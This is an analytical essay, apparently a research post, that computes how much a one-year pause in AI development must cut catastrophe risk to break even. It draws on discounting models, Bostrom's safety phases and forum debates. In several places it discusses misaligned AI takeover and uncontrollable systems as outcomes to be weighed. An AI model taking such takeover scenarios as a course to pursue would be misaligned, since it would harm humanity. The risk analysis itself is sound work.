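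Delay might also have permanent benefits. Governments might use the year to agree on rules that spread AI's benefits more fairly, and those rules might shape everything that follows. A 1% chance of raising all later welfare by 1.33% would cancel the loss in the second row. We know little about either chance, and including only the one that supports the conclusion we favour would be a mistake.

### How a pause could become a permanent ban

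A ban would forfeit AI's benefits, but it would also remove the risk of an AI catastrophe. Let x be the chance that a one-year pause becomes a ban, and let b be the value of a future without advanced AI, as a fraction of a good future with it. If the catastrophe leaves nothing, the pause breaks even when

1 − p = (1 − x)(1 − p + Δ) + xb

The left side is the value of going ahead now. On the right are the pause that ends as planned and the pause that doesn't. Leaving out the negligible cost of the postponed year, this gives

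Δ* = x[(1 − p) − b]/(1 − x)

Here Δ is the cut in risk if the pause does end.

| Chance that the pause becomes a ban | Threshold if a future without AI is worth nothing | Threshold if it is worth half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09 points | 0.04 points |
| 1% | 0.91 points | 0.40 points |
| 5% | 4.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 10% | 10 points | 4.4 points |

If a pause has a 10% chance of leading to a ban that loses everything, it would only break even if it made AI perfectly safe, because it would replace a 10% chance of losing the future to AI with a 10% chance of losing it to a ban. If a future without AI is worth more than 90% of a good future with it, a ban is better than developing AI at a 10% risk. The threshold is then negative, meaning a pause could be justified even if it slightly raised the risk from AI.

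The value of b depends mainly on whether people could settle space without advanced AI. If a ban confined humanity to Earth, b would be practically zero, because by Bostrom's figures ten billion people on Earth are a ten-trillionth of the population that the supercluster could support. The value might be close to one if people could reach the stars more slowly by other means.

A temporary moratorium can end or become permanent. In 1974 biologists halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed the following year under safety rules. In 2011 Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for what was supposed to be three months, but they never reopened, and the country closed its last nuclear plant in 2023. An AI pause could also become permanent if it required developers to prove that their systems were safe and nobody could agree on what would count as proof.

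A ban of several decades is different from one that lasts forever. Suppose people have a 1% chance each century of lifting a ban. It would last 10,000 years on average, which is only a hundred-thousandth of a billion years. The greater danger is that humanity dies out before lifting it. At an extinction risk of 0.001% a year, Ord's upper limit for natural causes, the chance of that is about 9%. Assuming AI would have removed that risk, a 1% chance of such a ban gives a threshold of about 0.08 points. If human-made dangers raised the extinction risk to 0.1% a year, and AI would have removed those too, the threshold would be about 0.8 points.

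Going ahead could also lead to a ban, for example if an AI disaster killed millions of people and frightened the survivors. So x should be the amount by which a pause *raises* the chance of a permanent ban. An orderly pause might lower that chance.

Some people now discuss much longer delays. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord argues that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues in which the two countries agree to put off superintelligence until 2040. They would spend the time on alignment and keep the arrangement reversible. For someone who counts all future generations, a cut in risk of only about ten parts in a billion would justify ten years of pure postponement, so the deal's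 reversibility would matter far more than its length.

### How much the future has to be worth

We can also fix the cut in risk and ask how valuable the future must be to justify the delay. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) does this for science as a whole. Faster science makes people healthier and richer, but it brings forward dangerous discoveries. The paper's model compares a year of normal science with a year's pause. Clancy finds that the benefits outweigh the harms forecasters expect, as long as the new dangers cannot end civilisation. Once extinction is possible, the answer depends on how likely it is and what the long-run future is worth.

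Clancy measures the future in years of present world welfare, so 100 means a century of life for everyone alive today at their current level of welfare. The probabilities come from a tournament in which about 170 people debated existential risks. Half were experts on the subject and half were *superforecasters*, people with a good record of predicting short-term events. The yearly extinction risk he derives from the experts' answers is about 140 times as high as the one he derives from the superforecasters' answers.

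The pause is better if the long-run future is worth more than 95 to 472 years of present welfare under the experts' forecasts, or about 19,000 to 91,000 years under the superforecasters', depending on how the model treats health. Clancy calculates that the lower ends of these ranges correspond to discount rates of 1.4% and 0.05% a year. He leans towards the superforecasters, but the two groups still disagreed after discussing their forecasts, so people who agree about the value of the future could still reach opposite conclusions about faster science.

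The same method works for AI. If a good future is worth λ years of present welfare in total, the earlier formula for a postponement with a fixed end date becomes, in the running example,

Δ* = 0.8/(λ − 2)

| Value of a good future, in years of present welfare | Break-even risk reduction, in points |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 |
| 500 | 0.16 |
| 20,000 | 0.004 |

A delay that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would therefore be worthwhile for anyone who values a good future at more than about 800 years of present welfare. A future could be worth that much even if humanity never settled other galaxies.

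### Putting a limit on the value of the future

Extremely unlikely outcomes can dominate the value of the future. Clancy gives the example of a one-in-a-trillion chance that humans colonise the galaxy. The population might then be a billion times larger and last for billions of years, so that chance would be worth at least a million years of present welfare. Someone who doesn't want such unlikely outcomes to determine what we do about AI might cap the value of any future.

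The effect of a limit on the future's value depends on how the limit works. If it cuts the value of a good future to 500 years of present welfare, and each of those years still counts in full, the threshold for a delay rises to 0.16 points. If value instead levels off, any future longer than a few thousand years is about as good as it can be. A million-year future that starts a year late would then lose almost nothing, so the threshold would be close to zero.

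A limit of the second kind also makes a permanent ban less harmful, because people might get most of the available value without AI. If they could get half of it, a 1% chance of a ban would add 0.40 points instead of 0.91. So bounded valuations weaken both Bostrom's argument for accepting delay and the strongest reason a patient person could have for refusing it.

### If the future is short or disappointing

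The paper *High risk, low reward* argues that people who are pessimistic about existential risk should not expect a long future. In its simplest model, every century has the same value and the same chance of ending in extinction. If that chance is 20%, the expected future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand. Saving humanity from one danger therefore achieves less if another will probably destroy humanity a few centuries later.

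The threshold for a one-year delay is roughly the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, multiplied by 1 − p. An extinction risk of 0.1% per century gives a threshold of 0.0009 percentage points, and a risk of 20% per century gives 0.2 points, which is more than 200 times higher. These thresholds stay the same even if later centuries are much better than this one. Delay loses only the chance that extinction happens during the extra year, and a more valuable future increases both that expected loss and the expected benefit of reducing catastrophe risk by the same factor.

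A pessimist who thinks the future is astronomically valuable has to believe in a *time of perils*, meaning that the risk is high now but will fall very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. For example, if the risk were 20% a century for five centuries and 0.01% a century after that, the expected future would be worth about 330,000 years and the threshold would be about 0.0003 percentage points, as long as the delay didn't prolong the dangerous period. *High risk, low reward* finds little support for this hypothesis.

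The paper is right that a high risk in every century makes an enormous expected future impossible, but this is not a strong argument against delaying AI by a year. Even at 20% a century, the delay would have to remove only a fiftieth of the 10% baseline risk to be justified. The 20% figure also includes the danger from AI, which p already covers, so the risk from everything else should be lower.

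People might also survive for a long time but achieve only a tenth of what they could have. This would reduce the value lost to a delay and the value lost to a catastrophe by the same proportion, so the threshold for a postponement would hardly change. The threshold for a possible ban would fall, because a ban would give up a less valuable future with AI. But if futures with human survivors were worse than nothing on average, say because of enormous suffering, extinction would no longer count as a loss and the formula would not apply.

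Doubts about how good the future will be may also change what people should do with the extra time. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes avoiding futures of roughly zero value, such as extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI, from improving the futures in which we survive. If a year of delay made every good future 1% better, the threshold would be about −0.9 percentage points, so the delay would be worthwhile even if it made a catastrophe slightly more likely.

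### Barnett's objection to slight and speculative gains

Many people refuse to accept large sacrifices now for a tiny improvement in humanity's chances. Matthew Barnett defended this position in November 2024 in Eevee's *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, a forum thread about a group that campaigns for a pause. He expects AI's main effects to be overwhelmingly positive. He would oppose a five-year delay that cut existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, but he might loudly advocate one that cut it by something like 10 points, though he finds a cut that large implausible.

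Another participant replied that for a utilitarian who counts future generations, extinction is many orders of magnitude worse than delay. Barnett answered that only an "unreasonably radical interpretation of longtermism" could justify delaying a cure for cancer by ten years for an extremely slight and speculative reduction in risk. He thinks even people who value future lives equally should discount the future a little, because predictions about the more distant future are less reliable.

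On Bostrom's figures, Barnett's five-year delay would be easily justified. Postponing a billion-year future by five years requires a risk cut of only 0.00000045 points, and the delay achieves 0.001 points, more than 2,000 times as much. But slight discounting reverses this conclusion. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, the running example requires a cut of 0.2 points, 200 times what the delay achieves. Even a rate of 0.001%, Ord's limit for natural extinction, requires 0.002 points, twice the delay's effect.

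Unreliable predictions are not a good reason for a constant discount rate, though, because the longest possible futures dominate the average. Barnett has a better argument in the word "speculative". Nobody can measure a change of 0.001 points, and a side effect of the pause could easily raise the risk by that much, so an advocate who relies on such a small cut doesn't know whether the pause helps or harms.

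This objection is much weaker against someone who expects a year's delay to cut the risk by a full percentage point. They would still need evidence, but they wouldn't need to assume a billion-year future, and they could appeal to the interests of living people, as Shulman and Thornley do for catastrophes in general. Barnett's two figures, spread over five years, come to 0.0002 and 2 percentage points per year of delay. Most of the thresholds worked out so far lie between these figures, in a range that his examples don't settle.

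### What would be left after an AI takeover

The calculations in this section assume that d, the share of value left after a catastrophe, is zero, although AI systems that replaced humanity might preserve much of that value. In 2003, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. AI successors would be intelligent life from Earth, so under this definition an AI takeover is an existential catastrophe only if the successors would achieve far less than humanity could have.

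*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that, for a total utilitarian, it matters little in itself whether AIs share human preferences. It matters more whether they are conscious or have preferences of their own, depending on the kind of utilitarian. The paper gives this as a big reason for having little sympathy with a pause. A reply objects that the vast majority of value will come from deliberate attempts to create it, and very little as a by-product of economic activity. If that is right, d would be close to zero if conscious AIs spent their time running factories, and large only if they wanted to do good.

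The next table shows how the thresholds for a billion-year future change with d. The last column applies if a future under a ban would be worth nothing.

| Value left after a takeover (d) | Pure postponement | 1% chance that later welfare is 1.33% lower | 1% chance of a permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00000009 points | 0.012 points | 0.91 points |
| 30% | 0.00000013 points | 0.017 points | 1.3 points |
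| 50% | 0.00000018 points | 0.024 points | 1.9 points |
| 90% | 0.0000009 points | 0.12 points | 10 points |

A high d makes little practical difference to a pure postponement, because the risk cut needed to break even is almost zero and stays almost zero when multiplied by ten. It makes a large difference when a ban is possible. If AI successors would preserve 90% of the value, even a 1% chance of a ban means that the pause must eliminate the entire baseline risk to break even, because a ban would lose the whole astronomical future and a takeover only a tenth of it.

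Few people care only about total welfare in the universe, whoever enjoys it. Suppose half of what someone values is humanity's survival and the other half is welfare in the distant future. A takeover that preserved 90% of that future welfare would leave 45% of what they value, while a ban would leave 50%, because humanity would survive. For this person, a 1% chance of a ban gives a threshold of about 0.8 points instead of 10.

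## What a year of delay could achieve

If the baseline risk is 10% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, a one-year delay lowers the risk by one percentage point. That is enough to justify a pure postponement at a 2% discount rate, which requires a cut of 0.8 points, but not a delay that permanently lowers consumption by 8%, which requires 1.2 points. The cut might be several points if developers spent the year testing a dangerous system they had built but not yet released, though a badly designed pause could fail to reduce the risk or even make AI more dangerous.

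### How much risk there is to remove

Estimates of the baseline risk vary enormously. The survey of AI researchers that Jones (2025) cites had a median of 5% or 10%. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) describes disputes between people who think AI has a better than 90% chance of killing everyone and people who think the chance is about 25%. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suspects that almost no one who has studied the subject thinks the danger is really small. Some of his readers disagreed. One recalled that the sceptic Quintin Pope had put the risk at around 1%, and another had met educated people who put it no higher than that. These remarks come from a forum where many people worry about AI, so they show the range of views but not how common each one is.

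The next table applies the range to a one-year delay, assuming safety work removes a tenth of the risk. The last three columns give break-even cuts for cases from earlier sections, recalculated for each baseline.

| Baseline risk | Points removed in a year | Time shift, 2% discount rate | Permanent 1.33% loss of welfare | Existing people only, AI ends ageing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.34 | 0.69 |
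| 5% | 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.28 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.81 | 1.22 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 9.0 | −0.81 | 0.14 | About zero |

At this rate of progress, the delay is worthwhile if the baseline risk is above roughly 6% counting only existing people, 8% assuming a time shift and 12% assuming the permanent loss. The survey's medians fall on both sides of the first two figures, so two researchers with ordinary views could disagree about a year's delay only because one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 10%.

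Nobody has measured how fast safety work reduces the risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses 10% a year as an example, and Bostrom tries a wide range of rates, including some he calls perhaps unrealistically extreme. People who think the danger is great often also think that alignment is very hard, so they may expect a year to achieve little. Those who put the baseline risk at 90% should still wait, even if the year makes AI no safer, because the table's threshold for a time shift is below zero at that baseline. Optimists may expect faster progress, but they start from a lower risk. Even if a year halved a 1% risk, the reduction would be only half a percentage point, which is below all three thresholds.

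### Why the timing of the year matters

A year of safety work could achieve much more at one stage of AI development than at another. Bostrom distinguishes two phases. In Phase 1, nobody can yet build the system that will eventually matter, so researchers must study weaker systems and develop methods they hope will carry over. Phase 2 begins when the system exists but developers have not yet released it widely. Researchers can then test the actual system, increase its abilities slowly and use it to help with safety work.

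He expects this to bring a "safety windfall" that soon runs out. Progress would be very fast for some weeks or months, while researchers try the most promising ideas. It would stay fast for about another year, return to roughly its Phase 1 rate for several years, and then become very slow.

To see how this affects the value of a year, suppose the risk is 10% when the system is ready. Safety work then removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for three months, 30% a year for the next nine months, and 10% a year after that. These rates are illustrative.

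| Time since the system was ready | Risk at the start | Risk at the end | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three months | 10% | 7.4% | 2.6 |
| Next nine months | 7.4% | 5.7% | 1.7 |
| Second year | 5.7% | 5.1% | 0.6 |

The first year removes 4.3 points, more than three times the threshold for even the permanent loss. The second removes less than 0.6 points, too little to justify delay in any of the three cases in the earlier table. The best pause in this example is therefore one year. Bostrom gets a similar result for many starting risks and rates of progress. The best pause in his scenarios often lasts months or a few years, because people keep dying and the benefits of AI are pushed further back while safety progress slows.

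When he also lets people choose how quickly to get through Phase 1, going faster is often best. In one scenario the system would normally take five years to build, but for some levels of risk the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then take more time before launching it.

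This advice is risky if people might not slow down at the end. Suppose they could skip a year of Phase 1 in which safety work would have lowered the risk from 11.1% to 10%. Skipping it raises the final risk by 0.6 percentage points if the one-year pause follows, and by 1.1 points if it doesn't. Assuming a time shift and a 2% discount rate, having AI a year sooner is worth more than the first increase but less than the second, so hurrying is a good plan only if the later pause is more likely than not. Bostrom himself notes that intense competition drives development now, and a company about to release the most valuable product in history may find it especially hard to wait.

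It is also unclear which phase we are in. When Amodei called for an extra year or two, AI was, by his account, already helping to build its successors. If today's systems are similar enough to the dangerous ones, researchers could get part of the windfall now. If the dangerous systems will work quite differently, a pause now would mostly produce ordinary Phase 1 progress.

Researchers may not be able to tell how much risk they have removed, even once the system is finished. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so a system with a 10% risk has a 90% chance of passing and one with a 20% risk has an 80% chance. If a system were equally likely to have either risk beforehand, and its risk stayed the same, five passes in a row would make the 10% risk only 1.8 times as likely as the 20% risk. Tests like these can identify a very risky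 system, but they can't show that a year of delay has lowered the risk by one percentage point.

### Pauses when the danger continues after release

In Houlden's extension of Jones's model, AI carries a risk in every year that people use it, so safety work done before release continues to help for years. If people use AI for 20 years at a risk of 1% a year, the total risk is about 18.2%. If a pause lowers the yearly risk by 0.1 points, to 0.9%, the total falls by about 1.7 points, to 16.5%.

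Houlden also calculates the best length for a pause. He assumes that the yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by about 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In some cases the best pause was five years, which lowers the risk to 0.6% a year, or 13 years, which lowers it to 0.27%. A lower discount rate made the best pause much longer. In many other cases the best choice seemed to be no pause.

In August 2025 he added a correction. His code had searched for the best pause only among similar plans, not all possible ones. Such a search can miss a worthwhile long pause if a much shorter one would lose more than it gains. He left the original table in place, but with the corrected code, some length of pause is best for additional values of the inputs, so his original results were too unfavourable to pausing.

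The model also includes ordinary economic growth of 2% a year when AI is switched off. This makes AI less valuable, because people can get richer without it. In one case with nearly logarithmic utility, the longest people should run a dangerous AI falls from 37 years to 15. Houlden warns against taking any of these numbers too literally. He adds that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people also invest in safety research, so the improvement he assumes probably depends on that investment.

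### Other dangers during the wait

During a year of delay, something other than AI could still cause an existential catastrophe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delay tends to lower the total risk if the danger from AI is large compared with all other existential risks combined, and to raise it if the danger from AI is comparatively small.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* makes this more precise. It treats the extinction risk from other causes as something that builds up until people launch AI. Let λ be that yearly risk and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk from AI. Waiting is best until the AI risk falls to

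p = λ/(λ + r)

With λ at 0.1% and r at 10%, that is about 1%. Someone who started at 10% would wait more than 20 years. Under Bostrom's basic model, launching immediately is better from the same starting point, because that model includes the deaths of existing people during the wait, while this model includes only the chance that humanity dies out.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider technology in general. They start with state risks that depend on the level of technology, such as the danger from nuclear weapons. If A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly risk at that level and Ȧ is the speed of progress there, the total risk that builds up over time is

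X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

and humanity's chance of surviving is e^(−X). Dividing by the speed of progress gives the time people spend at each level. Moving faster through a dangerous level therefore lowers the total, even if the yearly risk rises for a while as people reach more dangerous technology. If progress stopped for good, the risk would continue at the same yearly rate until a catastrophe eventually happened.

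They also expect people to take more care as they get richer or their prospects improve, because they have more to lose.

This is a good argument against stopping progress forever, but a weak one against delaying AI by a year. As calculated earlier, even a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes raises the threshold by only 0.09 percentage points. The idea that people will take more care also assumes that they regulate technology in the best possible way, which seems optimistic for AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that faster progress can raise the total risk if safety measures improve at a rate that doesn't depend on technological progress, because dangerous technology may then advance faster than they do. People who want a pause believe this is happening with AI.

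### When speed itself is dangerous

Speed has a different effect on transition risks, such as a new virus escaping from the laboratory that created it, or a new AI proving uncontrollable as soon as someone runs it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose that the yearly risk from new steps rises with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If people go half as fast, they also take twice as long, so the total risk is proportional to

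Ȧ^(ζ − 1)

When ζ is one, as in Jones's model, speed has no direct effect on total risk, because people take the same dangerous steps either way. When ζ is above one, taking many steps at once is more dangerous than taking them one after another, so slowing down reduces total risk.

Suppose the most dangerous stage of AI development would take one year and carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. Spending two years on it would be a one-year delay. The last column of the table shows what happens if the stage takes only six months.

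| Value of ζ | Stage takes one year | Stage takes two years | Stage takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 13.8% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 10% | 9.4% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 10% | 5.1% | 19.0% |

A ζ of about 1.13 would justify the delay at the 0.81-point threshold for a time shift. We don't know the value of ζ for AI, but there are reasons to expect it to be above one. For example, if new models arrive every few months, researchers have less time to learn from one before the next is in use.

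The last column shows how dangerous the jump in progress after a pause could be if computing power and better algorithms accumulated in the meantime. With a ζ of 2, a pause followed by a stage half as long would nearly double the risk. Bostrom adds that society would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first. In an extreme case, a pause might last until ordinary home computers could run dangerous models, by which point no government could control them.

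To address this problem, a rule could also limit data centres, or let developers use the stored-up computing power only gradually. A steady slowdown avoids the problem better than a complete stop because there is no sudden restart, which supports the kind of pacing Amodei proposes.

### How a pause could backfire

Work on AI might also move to less careful developers. Suppose a pause lowers the risk from 10% to 9% but might put a developer twice as dangerous in the lead, which would make the risk 18%. If the chance of that is above about 11%, the pause raises the overall risk. If the chance is above about 2%, the pause reduces risk by less than the threshold of 0.81 points. A well-timed pause is much less vulnerable to this problem. If it lowered the risk to 5.7%, as in the example of a finished system, it would still reach the threshold even with a 60% chance of putting a developer twice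 as dangerous in the lead.

Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Badly written rules might take up safety staff's time with paperwork. Countries might sign an agreement and then cheat, or accuse each other of cheating and come into conflict. A recession could make people more hostile to each other, and the powers needed to enforce a pause could help a government become totalitarian. A campaign for a pause could do harm even if it failed, by discrediting people who warn of danger or by provoking AI companies into playing the danger down.

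Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures, and some of them are unlikely to happen together. A loose agreement might let work continue in secret, while a very strict one would be more likely to become permanent. So we shouldn't count every item on his list against any one pause. He also mentions possible benefits. For example, a failed campaign for a pause might persuade governments to spend more on safety as a compromise.

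The danger also depends on who pauses. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new authority, and it ends when a rival catches up. He says any such lead is now only a few months, but even three months would remove 2.6 points in the example above. A rival that saw strong evidence of danger might also agree to stop.

A pause by one government could last longer, but it brings more risk of bureaucracy and of work moving into the military. An international ban is harder to escape and to end. Bostrom suggests a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China stop large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. This would address the worry about less careful rivals, at least for developers who need such centres, but it depends on both governments trusting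 the inspections.

### The exchange rates that people have stated

A few people have said how much risk they would accept to avoid a year of delay. In one online discussion, a participant put the figure at about 0.1 percentage points of existential risk. Another thought this was far too high and guessed that society would accept closer to 0.01 points. They said they would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly accepted a 0.1% risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner.

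The two were partly answering different questions. The first participant was imagining a world in which the United States had already taken strong action against AI risk and had delayed AI by many years. They thought that each year there was about a 1% chance of an outside shock breaking down this careful arrangement, which might make AI much more dangerous. If a shock would add ten points to the risk, a 1% chance of one is enough to account for the 0.1 points. Without such shocks, they would accept a year's delay for a cut of only 0.002 points, which is less than the figure their critic proposed for society.

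They also doubted that governments are so careful in practice, since governments tolerate large nuclear risks that they could reduce. They suggested that people might judge an extra risk from speeding up more harshly than an equal risk from failing to slow down. The break-even formula treats the two as the same.

Others think we should slow AI down only if each year of delay removes more than one percentage point of extinction risk. The next table lists assumptions that would produce each rate in the running example. The last column shows how long someone with a fixed rate would keep waiting if the risk started at 10% and fell by a tenth every year.

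| Stated rate, in points per year | Assumptions that would produce it | Years of delay it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | Pure postponement, with humanity's end fixed about 20,000 years from now | 59 |
| 0.01 | Pure postponement, with the end fixed about 4,000 years from now | 44 |
| 0.1 | Pure postponement, with the end fixed about 400 years from now, or a 1% yearly chance of a shock that adds ten points of risk | 22 |
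| 1 | Welfare permanently 1.1% lower | None |

The longest delays in the table assume that safety work keeps its pace for decades, which is doubtful given Bostrom's phases. The lower rates also don't depend on concern for the distant future. If a year's delay cost people only 8% of one year's income, the threshold would be about 0.07 points, between the two rates in the first discussion.

The 1-point rate is too high for someone who cares about a long future and expects a pure postponement. It is easier to explain for someone who counts mainly people alive today. If AI ends ageing, that person's threshold can range from about 0.3 to 1.9 points, depending on how much AI improves daily life and whether they discount later years.

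One critic objects that consistently following the 1-point rule would probably lead to human extinction within a century. A 1% risk taken every year does add up to 63% over 100 years, but the rule is about when to launch AI, and if people launch it only once, they don't face that risk every year. The objection is stronger if each new generation of AI brings a new danger. A separate weakness is that, if developers don't check the remaining risk, the rule would let them launch at a 50% risk when another year of work would remove only 0.9 points, even though the threshold for a time shift is zero at that baseline.

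Even the 1-point rule can justify a long delay if the risk is high enough. If the risk starts at 25% and falls by a tenth each year, the rule would justify waiting nine years. Another participant in these debates thinks a delay of about ten years would probably make sense under the rule, with AI systems no more capable than top human experts working under close control during that time. Those systems might prevent many of the deaths that are a major reason not to wait. The rule would not support the much longer pauses that some campaigners want. But this participant sees only about a 7% chance that the world will do nearly as much about AI risk as the rule would require.
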